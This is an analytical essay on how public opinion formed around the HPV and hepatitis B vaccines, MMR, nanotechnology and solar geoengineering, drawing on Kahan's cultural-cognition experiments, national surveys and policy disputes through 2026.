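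By April 2007, the HPV vaccine had been national news for months, and much of the coverage was partisan. If that coverage had already made opinions about the vaccine a mark of group membership, the participants who read no arguments should have been sharply divided. They differed by only 0.16 points on a four-point scale. Either most of them had not followed the news, or the news had made only a slight impression and it took new arguments to bring out the disagreement. Both possibilities weaken the claim that the first few months fixed public opinion of the vaccine.

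Comparisons between the groups with experts and those without also need care, because the team questioned the groups without experts first and the debate continued before it questioned the others. Druckman and McGrath's objection to such designs also applies here. Someone who trusts a stranger with familiar values may just be making a reasonable guess about who is honest.

### Sex, age and parental authority

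The two vaccines differed in much more than their launches. Hepatitis B spreads through sex but also passes from mother to baby at birth, so a doctor can explain a newborn's dose without mentioning sex. The HPV vaccine works only before exposure, so the recommendation to give it at 11 or 12 prompts parents to think about when their daughter will start having sex. The vaccine was recommended only for girls, which led to arguments about how girls should behave. A school requirement is also harder to defend to parents who think the decision should be theirs when pupils do not catch the disease in classrooms.

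The political climate was also different in 1991, when Fox News did not exist and the parties were less hostile to each other. Kahan can reply that hepatitis B vaccination remained widely accepted through the same partisan years in which the HPV vaccine became controversial. But hepatitis B vaccination was routine by then, and anyone looking for a political fight had little to gain from attacking a requirement most families had already met.

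A slower launch of the HPV vaccine would have removed some of these differences, since both sexes would have had the vaccine from the beginning and there would have been no early mandate campaign. But parents would still have had to decide whether to vaccinate an 11-year-old against a sexually transmitted virus. Merck's reputation explains less than it might seem to, because the company also made one of the hepatitis B vaccines.

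In 2008 England's health service began offering HPV vaccination in school, only to girls, at age 12 and 13, without making it compulsory. HPV is sexually transmitted, and the girls were almost the same age as those offered the vaccine in the United States, yet more than 80% of the first year's group had all three doses. Some religious schools and parents objected, but there was no national fight. The link to sex, the girls' age and the restriction to girls were evidently not enough to keep uptake low.

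The English result fits Kahan's argument, but it may also reflect convenience. In England, nurses gave the vaccine at school, it was free, and a parent only had to sign a form. American parents had to make appointments and perhaps deal with an insurer. These differences may explain more of the gap in uptake than anything the public had heard about the vaccine, and would have done so even without Merck's lobbying.

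### HPV vaccination after the fights

The gap between HPV and other teenage vaccines narrowed after the legislative campaigns ended but did not close, as would be expected if the launch had done lasting harm. In the CDC's national survey for 2023, 61% of 13- to 17-year-olds had completed the HPV series and 77% had had at least one dose. About 89% had received the tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough booster, which doctors offer at the same age and often at the same visit. Comparing these two vaccines avoids most of the problem of comparing teenagers with babies. But most states require the booster for school and few require the HPV vaccine, which partly explains the remaining gap. Completing the HPV series also became easier in 2016, when the CDC cut the number of doses from three to two for children who start before they turn 15.

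The controversy also shaped the law. After legislatures rejected HPV vaccine requirements in 2007, few officials wanted to propose them again. A parent in 2023 who had never heard of the Texas dispute was still less likely to have a vaccinated child because of how it ended. A first frame can therefore have effects for many years even if nobody remembers it, and a survey of attitudes would not detect them.

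Virginia's legislature required the HPV vaccine for girls from 2008 but let parents refuse it after reading some information, and the state's vaccination rates in the following years were unremarkable. Rhode Island's health department added the vaccine for seventh-graders of both sexes in 2015 by regulation, a route similar to the one used for hepatitis B. The state has had some of the highest HPV vaccination rates in the country, but its rates were already high before the rule, so the rule doesn't fully explain them. Mississippi for many years had one of the best kindergarten vaccination rates in the country and one of the worst for HPV, which its strict school rules didn't cover. Rhode Island votes Democratic and Mississippi Republican, which fits a partisan explanation, but they differ just as much in income, access to doctors and school vaccine requirements.

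The issue did last for a while among politicians. In September 2011, four years after the Texas order, Perry was running for president, and rival candidates Michele Bachmann and Rick Santorum attacked the order in a televised Republican debate. Perry answered that he would have done it differently. The dispute was within one party and mainly about compulsion and Merck's money, and it reminded Republican viewers of the party's acceptable position. It is ambiguous evidence of durability, since the issue may have lasted only because candidates found it useful to bring it up again.

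### A press conference in London

The best-known vaccine scare of the period began in February 1998, when Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet*. They suggested a possible connection between the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and a syndrome of bowel disease and autism, but wrote that they had not proved one. At a press conference to launch the paper, Wakefield went further and said that parents should have their children given the three vaccines separately until more was known. Few parents read *The Lancet*, but they heard his advice on television.

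In England, vaccination coverage at age two fell from about 91% in 1997–98 to 80% in 2003–04. It was back above 92% by 2012–13, three years after *The Lancet* had retracted the study. About two thirds of the fall came after 2000–01, when coverage was still 87%. Those were the years when newspapers wrote about the vaccine most and the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had had it. The press conference started the story, but its repetition in the press and in a political row seems to have caused most of the fall, as one would expect from the experiments on repetition.

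Americans could read about the same study. Yet Kahan reports that American coverage for MMR, whooping cough and polio stayed at or above the official target of 90% for over a decade, and that fewer than 1% of children had no vaccines, although rates were dangerously low in some communities. American states require MMR for school and Britain does not, so the difference may not reflect opinion. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the content of a first warning determines its effect.

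MMR coverage in England recovered slowly, over about 15 years, but fully by the usual measure. Most parents who had babies in 2012 had not been parents in 1998. Children who had missed the vaccine remained unprotected as they grew up, and many of those who caught measles in a large outbreak around Swansea in Wales in 2012 and 2013 were of secondary-school age. Distrust of MMR did not stop most parents in England from accepting the HPV vaccine when it was introduced in 2008, while MMR coverage was still below its old level.

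### What happened to the quiet vaccine

In 2013 Kahan wrote that most Americans did not share the critics' hostility to childhood vaccination. He warned against grouping vaccine refusal with partisan doubts about climate change or evolution, because the comparison could help create the division it described. He never claimed that a vaccine introduced without controversy would always remain uncontroversial.

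The Covid-19 pandemic brought arguments over compulsory vaccination. In 2019, 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public schools. By 2023, 57% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats said so. Opinion about the vaccines' risks had changed much less than opinion about compulsion. 88% of Americans still said that the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks, the same share as before the pandemic. Parents had known these vaccines for decades, so later events must have caused the party gap to widen within four years.

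Hepatitis B vaccination began to fall at about that time. *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) discusses an analysis of 1,338,961 American infants' records that Masters led at the health data company Truveta. In 2022, 79.8% of infants had the vaccine in their first 24 hours, but by June 2026 only 65.6% did. The decline started in July 2023, more than two years before federal advisers changed their recommendation. Masters attributes it to hesitancy, misinformation and confusion among parents who hear different things from different authorities. The analysis does not identify parents' politics. Some babies who miss the birth dose get the vaccine a few weeks later, so the 14-point fall does not mean that another 14% of children are left unprotected.

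On 5 December 2025, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on vaccines, voted 8 to 3 to leave the decision about the birth dose to parents when the mother has tested negative for the virus, and to suggest that those who decline it wait at least two months (CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025)). Panel members argued that most such babies were at low risk and that vaccination should be an individual right, according to Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth*. One member called the American policy an "outlier" among other countries. Medical Economics reported that the vice chair spoke of weighing public health against personal autonomy and parents' authority over their children.

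Parental authority had been one of the main objections to the HPV mandates. The hepatitis B vaccine had avoided that objection when it was introduced, but faced it 34 years after the CDC's recommendation. The objection came through the same administrative process that had kept the vaccine out of politics. Expert committees can provide that protection only while politicians leave them alone, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, had removed all 17 members of the panel and appointed replacements.

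The panel kept its recommendation for babies whose mothers test positive. These babies are in the most danger, since an untreated infection from birth can bring a lifetime liver cancer risk as high as 25%, according to American Academy of Pediatrics figures that accompany the interview with Masters. Vaccination fell among them too in 2026, even though the new advice still told their parents to vaccinate. The argument over the advice may have left these parents with a general doubt, and Masters and colleagues suggest that the declines could reflect broader distrust of medical interventions.

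Parents in 2023 were also different people from those who first heard of the vaccine from a paediatrician in 1991. Each year brings new parents, and many first hear about the birth dose during pregnancy, in the maternity ward, or now from a podcast or a relative. A quiet introduction leaves them a routine but no memorable frame, so each new group has to be persuaded again. Relying on the routine to do this seems to have worked for about thirty years, much longer than any effect in the experiments lasted.

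### Policy at the end of 2026

On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, set aside the hepatitis B vote, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving and found that Kennedy had not followed the law on balanced advisory panels. Murphy also blocked a January CDC decision that had cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, removing several including hepatitis B. After the appeal hearing in October, Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the government had appealed only over the appointments. The panel had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

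President Trump tried again on 10 August with an executive order. It calls for a shorter list of recommended vaccines, urges states to reconsider their school requirements and directs that the MMR vaccine be split into three, which is close to what Wakefield advised in 1998. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) cites legal scholars who say such an order cannot change the schedule by itself, and the July 2025 schedule remained in place. The health policy organisation KFF also expected no sweeping effect, partly because states are increasingly separating their policies from federal advice (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026). A coalition of states is also suing over the January cuts, and a federal judge in California has allowed the case to proceed (Law360, *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge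 To HHS Vax Overhaul*).

The HPV vaccine was not among the six that the CDC tried to remove from the universal list. *One shot or two?* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that in September 2026, 20 years after the vaccine's launch, both federal officials and the doctors' organisations fighting them in court were considering whether one dose might be enough instead of two. An observer in 2007 would probably have expected, from the two introductions, that the HPV vaccine rather than the hepatitis B vaccine would be in political trouble two decades later.

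## Nanotechnology: a predicted division and what followed

Kahan's team studied the HPV vaccine when it was already in the news. With nanotechnology, they were able to test Americans who had heard almost nothing about the technology. They then publicly predicted how opinion might develop.

### From grey goo to inhaled particles

The best-known early warning about nanotechnology came from one of its enthusiasts, the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material. The idea of such machines consuming every living thing became known as "grey goo". Drexler also founded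 an organisation to prepare society for the technology, with a focus on balanced discussion, according to the Foresight Institute's *US Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004).

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much larger audience with an essay in the magazine *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products might copy themselves, and that scientists should give up some lines of research. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a halt to making new nanomaterials. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The following year he wrote that he had never used the expression, but he cited the drug thalidomide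 as a precedent for unforeseen harm.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report of July 2004 treated self-replicating machines as too remote to need regulation and concentrated on tiny manufactured particles, which can be more toxic than larger pieces of the same substance. It recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals and that factories avoid releasing them. Within about four years of Joy's essay, self-replicating machines were no longer the main concern among scientists and officials. Most of the public had never encountered the warning about them. In a survey for the report, 29% of British people said they had heard of nanotechnology. Of those who could say roughly what it was, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse.

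### The 2006 experiment

In December 2006 Kahan's team surveyed 1,862 American adults online. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The remaining 350 or so also read two paragraphs, in random order. One listed benefits such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease. The other said that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security, but it did not mention self-replicating machines.

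*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) compared two predictions. Polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, so some researchers expected everyone else to warm to it as they learned more. Kahan's team expected people to divide by their values. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

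| Group | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |
| White | 2.67 | 2.76 | +0.09 |
| Black | 2.32 | 2.02 | −0.30 |

The overall average hardly moved because the groups moved in opposite directions. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists among participants who read only the definition, but 0.24 points less favourable among those who also read the paragraphs, a swing of 0.32 points. The gap between white and Black participants widened more, by 0.39 points. The team thought this was consistent with their theory because race and values overlap. The gap that opened between Republicans and Democrats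 was not statistically significant.

These differences are modest and come from a small group of 350 readers, with an average of fewer than 100 for each of the four types of values. The team also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant result in the predicted direction.

The researchers had better evidence against the idea that familiarity breeds approval. Among people who had heard only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet, and knowing about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about those. Familiarity varied with people's outlook and background. The team's model gave a strongly individualist white man with a doctorate a 63% chance of being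 familiar with the technology, compared with 10% for a Black American who was otherwise average.

More than 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% of those who read only the definition gave an opinion on its risks and benefits. The team concluded that people react emotionally before they have any information. In *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report that people's good or bad feelings about the technology predicted their answers about twice as strongly as their knowledge of it. However, someone who says that nanotechnology makes them feel good and then says that it is beneficial may just be giving the same answer twice.

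The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, also asked people a similar question in 2006. According to the National Science Board's *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018), 32% said they didn't know and another 19% thought the benefits and harms would be about equal. Only 9% thought the harms would be greater, compared with 36% in Kahan's sample. Many of the instant opinions in Kahan's experiment probably arose because the question offered four answers and no middle one.

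### The 2007 experiment

Between June and August 2007 the team recruited about 1,600 more people and used the same invented experts as in the HPV experiment. Half of the participants saw no experts. Some of them read only a definition of nanotechnology, and others also read an argument for suspending it until scientists knew more about the risks and an argument for continuing in the meantime. Participants then answered seven questions that measured their concern on a six-point scale.

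The unsigned arguments moved communitarians from 3.63 to 3.76 and individualists from 3.66 to 3.57, a shift of 0.22 points relative to each other. Hierarchical and egalitarian people moved apart by only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. Liberals and conservatives had diverged in 2006 but did not diverge this time.

The other 800 people read the same arguments under the experts' photographs and book titles. When an egalitarian expert wanted to suspend development and a hierarchical one wanted to continue, readers were more divided than those given unsigned arguments. When the experts swapped positions, egalitarians became the more favourable group. When people were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the division almost disappeared. The team concluded that people rely more on who is speaking than on whether an argument suits them. All these shifts were within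 a narrow range, with every values group averaging between 3.28 and 3.76 whoever was speaking.

### What the researchers predicted

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center in Washington and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up in 2005, helped to fund the research and announced the 2006 results. In the headline of *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, the project said that American attitudes could divide like those on nuclear power and global warming. John Gastil, a member of the research team, said it was "fair to anticipate" such a division as the technology became better known. David Rejeski, the project's director, said the time for reaching the public before it polarised was "closing fast".

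Donald Braman, another member, said that the findings did not make division inevitable, but that it was likely unless government, business and educators did more to engage the public. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) quoted Rejeski as saying that the way people received information could "make or break this technology". By 2009 he and Kahan were writing that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified food. They recommended that every major nanotechnology funding programme also pay for research on risk communication, which was their own field.

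The forecast is hard to refute because it was conditional and had no date. But the authors made clear what a division would look like by naming the subjects it would resemble.

### Opinion after the forecast

In 2009, Satterfield and colleagues published the first large meta-analysis, *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies*, which pooled 22 surveys conducted between 2002 and 2009 in North America, Europe and Japan. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the opposite by about three to one, and roughly 44% were unsure. The researchers took the large unsure group as a sign that opinion could still change a lot. People more familiar with nanotechnology viewed it slightly more favourably, but a meta-analysis of surveys can't show whether learning about it caused those views.

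Dietram Scheufele, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin, and colleagues ran national telephone surveys in 2004 and 2007. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010), a review of such work, describes several analyses of these surveys that link support for nanotechnology to attention to science news, trust in scientists and religious belief. One analysis found that religious Americans were less willing to fund the research, even when they knew a lot about it. This religious division might have grown into a political one, as it had over stem cells. Scheufele's group also found that nanotechnology scientists were in some respects more worried than the public about health and the environment, so public concern was not simply a matter of needing reassurance from experts.

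The longest series comes from the General Social Survey, which asked whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the harmful results. The 2018 figures are unweighted because they come from raw counts for the survey's *nanowill* variable. Weighting made little difference in 2016.

| Year | Benefits greater | About equal | Harms greater | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40% | 19% | 9% | 32% |
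| 2008 | 39% | 13% | 9% | 40% |
| 2010 | 37% | 9% | 11% | 43% |
| 2016 | 50% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| 2018 | 54% | 8% | 21% | 17% |

Between 2010 and 2018, the share with no opinion fell by 26 points, while the share answering "benefits" rose by 17 and the share answering "harms" rose by 10. The ratio of supporters to critics fell from more than three to one to about two and a half to one, so the optimists who expected familiarity to win everybody over were also wrong.

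In 2016, opinion differed most by science knowledge and sex. Among the quarter of adults who scored best on a test of basic science, 72% expected more benefit than harm and 8% expected more harm than benefit. In the lowest quarter, the figures were 29% and 24%. Men were more likely than women to expect more benefit (61% compared with 41%). The National Science Board's table has no breakdown by party or cultural values, so it can't show whether the predicted division occurred.

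Kahan's own 2014 survey comes closer. The squared correlation between conservative politics and perceived risk, which measures how much of their variation they share, was 42% for global warming and at most about 1% for nanotechnology. Seven years after the first forecast, a person's politics were almost no help in predicting their view of nanotechnology. People may still have divided along the hierarchy and individualism scales without dividing along party lines, but over global warming they had divided along both.

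Later work found no sign of a break. Barbara Herr Harthorn, an anthropologist who had worked on the 2009 meta-analysis, told California officials in a 2018 presentation that public acceptance was "stable over time", although people made it conditional on benefits and fairness. She also warned that the public hardly distinguished one nanomaterial from another, so a scandal over one might damage them all. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics noted that by 2020 the federal government's main report on attitudes to science no longer covered nanotechnology. The General Social Survey had no questions about it in 2021 or 2022. The evidence that opinion stayed calm is therefore weaker after 2018.

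### Why opinion stayed calm

Most Americans never received the information that had divided people in the experiments. Besley's review found that news coverage was rare and mostly about technical progress, with little on health risks or ethics. In annual telephone surveys, 42% of Americans in 2006 and 37% in 2009 had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology. Few people can have had an opinion clear enough to produce the bias that Druckman and Bolsen found in their nanotube experiments. Low coverage is an incomplete explanation, though, because journalists cover conflict and would have written about carbon nanotubes if senators had been fighting over them.

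The predicted fight did not take place. President Clinton, a Democrat, launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and George W. Bush, a Republican, signed the law that made it permanent in 2003, after the House of Representatives had passed its version by 405 votes to 19. The questions for Congress in the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2016) were about budgets, safety research, training and technical standards. This fits the party-cue account well but doesn't explain why neither party made nanotechnology a partisan issue. Environmental groups asked for restrictions, but the industry was small and spread over many sectors, and few voters would have noticed a ban or a subsidy.

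Nanotechnology also had no disaster publicly associated with it, although there were near misses. In March 2006, around 100 people in Germany had breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which investigators later found contained no nanoparticles. In 2008, researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused asbestos-like damage, and in 2009 Chinese doctors blamed nanoparticles for lung disease in seven factory workers, two of whom died. The share of Americans who expected more harm than benefit from nanotechnology was 9% in 2008 and 11% in 2010. A worse accident might have changed that, but a technology can become controversial without one. Europeans turned against genetically modified food even though there had been no mass poisoning.

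Early public engagement has been given more credit than the evidence supports. Scientists and officials had nuclear power and genetically modified food in mind, and *Public Perception*, from the American science museum network NISE Net, lists both among the precedents people feared nanotechnology would follow. The Royal Society had recommended public discussion, and researchers ran matching workshops in Britain and the United States, where participants concentrated on the benefits and judged energy uses more favourably than others (Scientist Live). Workshops like these reach dozens of people, and the museums reached many more, but the share of Americans who had heard nothing about nanotechnology stayed steady, which suggests that neither changed what the country as a whole knew. In France, protesters disrupted a national series of public debates in 2009 and 2010 and forced organisers to cancel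 some of them. Braman's condition for avoiding a division, a serious effort by government, business and educators, was never really met, but the division did not occur.

The last possible explanation is that people used nanotechnology without noticing. By 2010 manufacturers were advertising more than 1,000 consumer products that contained it, including sunscreens, clothes and sports equipment. Parents had to decide whether to accept the HPV vaccine, but nobody had to make a similar decision about nanotechnology. A third experiment by Kahan's team, in April 2008, supports the idea that people's views depend partly on which uses they are thinking about. Drawing attention to consumer goods made individualists more favourable and egalitarian communitarians more worried, while drawing attention to pollution monitoring had the opposite effect.

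People worry more about nanotechnology they can imagine taking into their bodies. In an Australian survey, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, 85% of the public saw a risk in food containing nanomaterials, compared with 55% of academics. Going unnoticed protects a technology only until someone wants to expose it. Genetically modified ingredients were just as invisible in European supermarkets until campaigners got them into the news. More recently, the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna used tiny particles of fat to carry genetic material into cells. Americans divided bitterly over them, but they argued about mandates, side effects and officials, and nanotechnology came up mainly in conspiracy theories.

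Of the five explanations, the most important seems to be that no party or large movement had a reason to fight over nanotechnology, since this also helps explain why coverage was thin and the products went unnoticed. But this is an inference from one case, and we can't test whether the public would have divided if a Republican leader had denounced the technology in the 2000s.

### From a laboratory split to a national one

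In the experiments, every participant read the arguments and answered immediately. The national swing can be roughly estimated as *s* × *e* × *r*, where *s* is the swing between two groups in the laboratory, *e* is the share of the public that ever receives similar information, and *r* is the share of the effect that remains when people are surveyed later. With the 0.32 points from 2006, a fifth of the public informed and half of the effect remaining, the national swing would be 0.03 points, too small for an ordinary survey to detect. If party leaders repeated the arguments every week, *e* and *r* would both approach 1. The experiments measured only *s*, but the forecast depended at least as much on *e* and *r*.

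Balanced arguments moved the same two groups apart by fairly similar amounts in the HPV vaccine experiment (0.41 points) and the 2006 nanotechnology experiment (0.32 points). The scales were the same length, though the nanotechnology figure comes from a single question instead of seven. Outside the laboratory, dozens of state legislatures took up the HPV vaccine, while nanotechnology went into products such as tennis rackets. To learn how well such experiments predict lasting division, researchers would also have to run them on undisputed risks such as food colourings.

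In the 2007 results, the same arguments produced a wide division, a reversed one or almost none, depending on which experts took which side. To forecast a division, the team therefore had to assume that real advocates would line up by their values, with egalitarians against nanotechnology and hierarchical individualists for it. Kahan and Rejeski called this the "natural tendency" of public debate. Nuclear power and genetically modified food were good historical examples, but they had come to mind because people had fought over them.

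## Solar geoengineering: from scientific proposal to state bans

Three Republican-governed states, Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana, have banned solar geoengineering since 2024. The best-known method would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up, and cool the planet for as long as somebody kept replacing them. The bans are surprising under the reasoning Kahan's team applied to nanotechnology, which implies that people who admire industry should also support solar geoengineering, because it would be a huge feat of engineering and nobody would have to burn less fuel.

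### Scientists speak first

Before 2006 few climate scientists discussed solar geoengineering in public, partly because they feared giving governments an excuse to keep polluting. That August the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, wrote about it in the journal *Climatic Change*. Sulphur pollution causes more than 500,000 early deaths a year by the estimate he used, but it also reflects sunlight, so cleaning the air makes the planet warmer. Crutzen suggested that putting a much smaller amount of sulphur into the stratosphere could replace the lost cooling. He cited the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo as a natural example, which cooled the world by about 0.5°C for about two years. He wrote that cutting emissions would be far better, but called the hope of sufficient cuts "a pious wish".

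In September 2009 the Royal Society published a longer assessment. Its working group thought that stratospheric particles would be cheap and quick but possibly dangerous. It recommended research and new rules, but insisted that emission cuts come first. The first authoritative accounts therefore presented solar geoengineering as a hazardous last resort that scientists should study. These accounts came from highly credible scientists, but appeared in a specialist journal and a technical report.

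Little of this reached the public. For a study published in 2011, Ashley Mercer and colleagues surveyed 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. They found that 8% could correctly define "geoengineering" and 45% could correctly define "climate engineering", though the meaning of the second term is much easier to guess.

### Tests that never took place

In autumn 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. The ETC Group, which had called for a halt to new nanomaterials, organised opposition. The scientists postponed the test and in 2012 cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people connected with the project.

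Researchers at Harvard planned to go further with SCoPEx, an experiment that would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere. In 2021 they arranged a trial flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the flight did not go ahead. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

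Neither test could have affected the climate. Opponents objected to where the research might lead and who would control it. Hundreds of academics agreed and backed a proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would stop funding research on the technology, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). In these years the organised opposition came mostly from environmentalists and their allies, as cultural cognition would predict.

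### The two-country experiment

While SPICE was preparing its balloon, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested whether the idea of geoengineering could calm the argument over climate change. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes their online experiment, run in July and August 2011 with 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England. They excluded 171 people who finished in under six minutes. The final version of the paper appeared in an academic journal in 2015.

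Each person first read one of three invented news stories. Everyone then read an extract that the team had assembled from two real articles and attributed to an invented journal, *Nature Science*. According to the extract, carbon dioxide leaves the air more slowly than scientists had thought, so the planned limits on emissions would not prevent flooded coasts and lasting droughts.

| Group | News story |
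|---|---|
| Control | A town requires property developers to guarantee the cost of traffic lights |
| Anti-pollution | Scientists call for stricter emission limits than the United Nations target, with pictures of smokestacks and a "Save the Climate" banner |
| Geoengineering | The same scientists call for investment in geoengineering instead of stricter limits, with drawings of carbon scrubbers and a cloud-spraying vessel |

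Participants then rated how convincing the *Nature Science* study was, from 0 to 10. They also said how far they agreed that its authors were biased, that computer models like theirs were unreliable and that policymakers should wait for more research. The team combined the four answers into one score, measured in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely answers spread. They measured polarisation as the gap in this score between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians.

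The average score was nearly the same in all three groups, but the gap between the two cultural types varied. Hierarchical individualists who had read about geoengineering rated the study 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had read about stricter limits. Egalitarian communitarians who had read about geoengineering rated it 0.20 lower than those who had read about stricter limits. The gap was therefore 0.37 standard deviations smaller after the geoengineering story. The effect appeared in both countries and was larger in the United States.

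But the gap was no smaller than in the control group, which had read about traffic lights, so hearing about geoengineering did not reduce the existing division. In the United States, at least, much of the difference between the geoengineering group and the group that read a call for stricter limits arose because that call made the division worse. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control group, since people usually hear about climate science together with proposals for what to do. That is fair, but it means the benefit depends on what people would otherwise have heard. More than half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians trusting the study less. The team counts this as a sign of open-mindedness, though a climate scientist might well see it as a loss.

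In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015), Andy Skuce, a writer for the climate website Skeptical Science, argued that the experiment's news story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion, or even to the views of geoengineering's advocates. The story presented geoengineering as more effective than stricter emission limits, whereas Crutzen and the Royal Society had presented it as a risky addition to them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the frame that scientists had used.

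It also did not measure what people thought of geoengineering. The team assumed that hierarchical individualists would find the technology appealing, because it suggests that human ingenuity can overcome natural limits, and looked for the effect of that appeal on their view of climate science. In a later experiment with Americans by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, reading about geoengineering did not make conservatives less sceptical of human-caused climate change.

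### Would people stop cutting emissions?

Many scientists had kept quiet before 2006 because of moral hazard, the possibility that the promise of a technical fix will weaken people's resolve to cut emissions. In the two-country experiment, people who read the geoengineering story were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the World Economic Forum's *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?* (2015), Kahan said of the fear of complacency, "We found exactly the opposite." This is a strong description of a small effect, and the questions were about concern, not about support for emission cuts.

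Other researchers have measured behaviour. Christine Merk and colleagues offered more than 650 Germans the chance to buy carbon offsets, and those who had learned about stratospheric particles spent no less than the others. In 2024 Merk and Gernot Wagner reported an experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users. People shown messages about geoengineering were about as willing to support an environmental charity as those shown ordinary climate messages.

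However, the way geoengineering is described can affect support for cutting emissions. In Raimi's experiment, people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less, while those who read that it would be disastrous worried more and supported cuts more. A cautious description like the Royal Society's is closer to the second version, so the scientists' caution may have protected support for emission cuts better than Kahan's more confident story would have.

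Two other experiments tested how descriptions affect opinion of the technology itself. In a British study from 2015, Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon found that people were more supportive when the text compared geoengineering to natural processes, as Crutzen had done with a volcano. In 2022 Toby Bolsen and colleagues found that negative descriptions reduced Americans' support for even studying stratospheric particles. Opinion was evidently easy to move in either direction, but both studies measured it right after people read the text, and experiments on other subjects suggest that most such effects would have faded within weeks.

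### An older story about spraying

Many people had already heard of chemtrails, the belief that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that the government or some hidden group is spraying on the public. The trails are mostly ice formed from the water in exhaust. The belief spread through talk radio and the internet in the late 1990s. By 2000, six years before Crutzen's article, federal agencies had published a fact sheet to rebut it.

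Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the chemtrails conspiracy theory in 2016. About 10% called it completely true and another 20% to 30% somewhat true, with no apparent difference between the parties. They also found that conspiracy theories had made up about 60% of what people wrote about geoengineering on social media over the previous decade. Someone who came across the word there was therefore more likely to see the chemtrails version than the Royal Society's. A 2026 paper by the legal scholars Hester and Segall, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, still puts belief in chemtrails at about 10%, but it may be repeating the 2016 figure.

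Private companies then made the story a little more plausible. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing tiny amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without telling anyone or asking for permission. The Mexican government announced a ban the following January. Stardust Solutions, a better-funded company, is developing its own particles and hopes governments will pay to use them.

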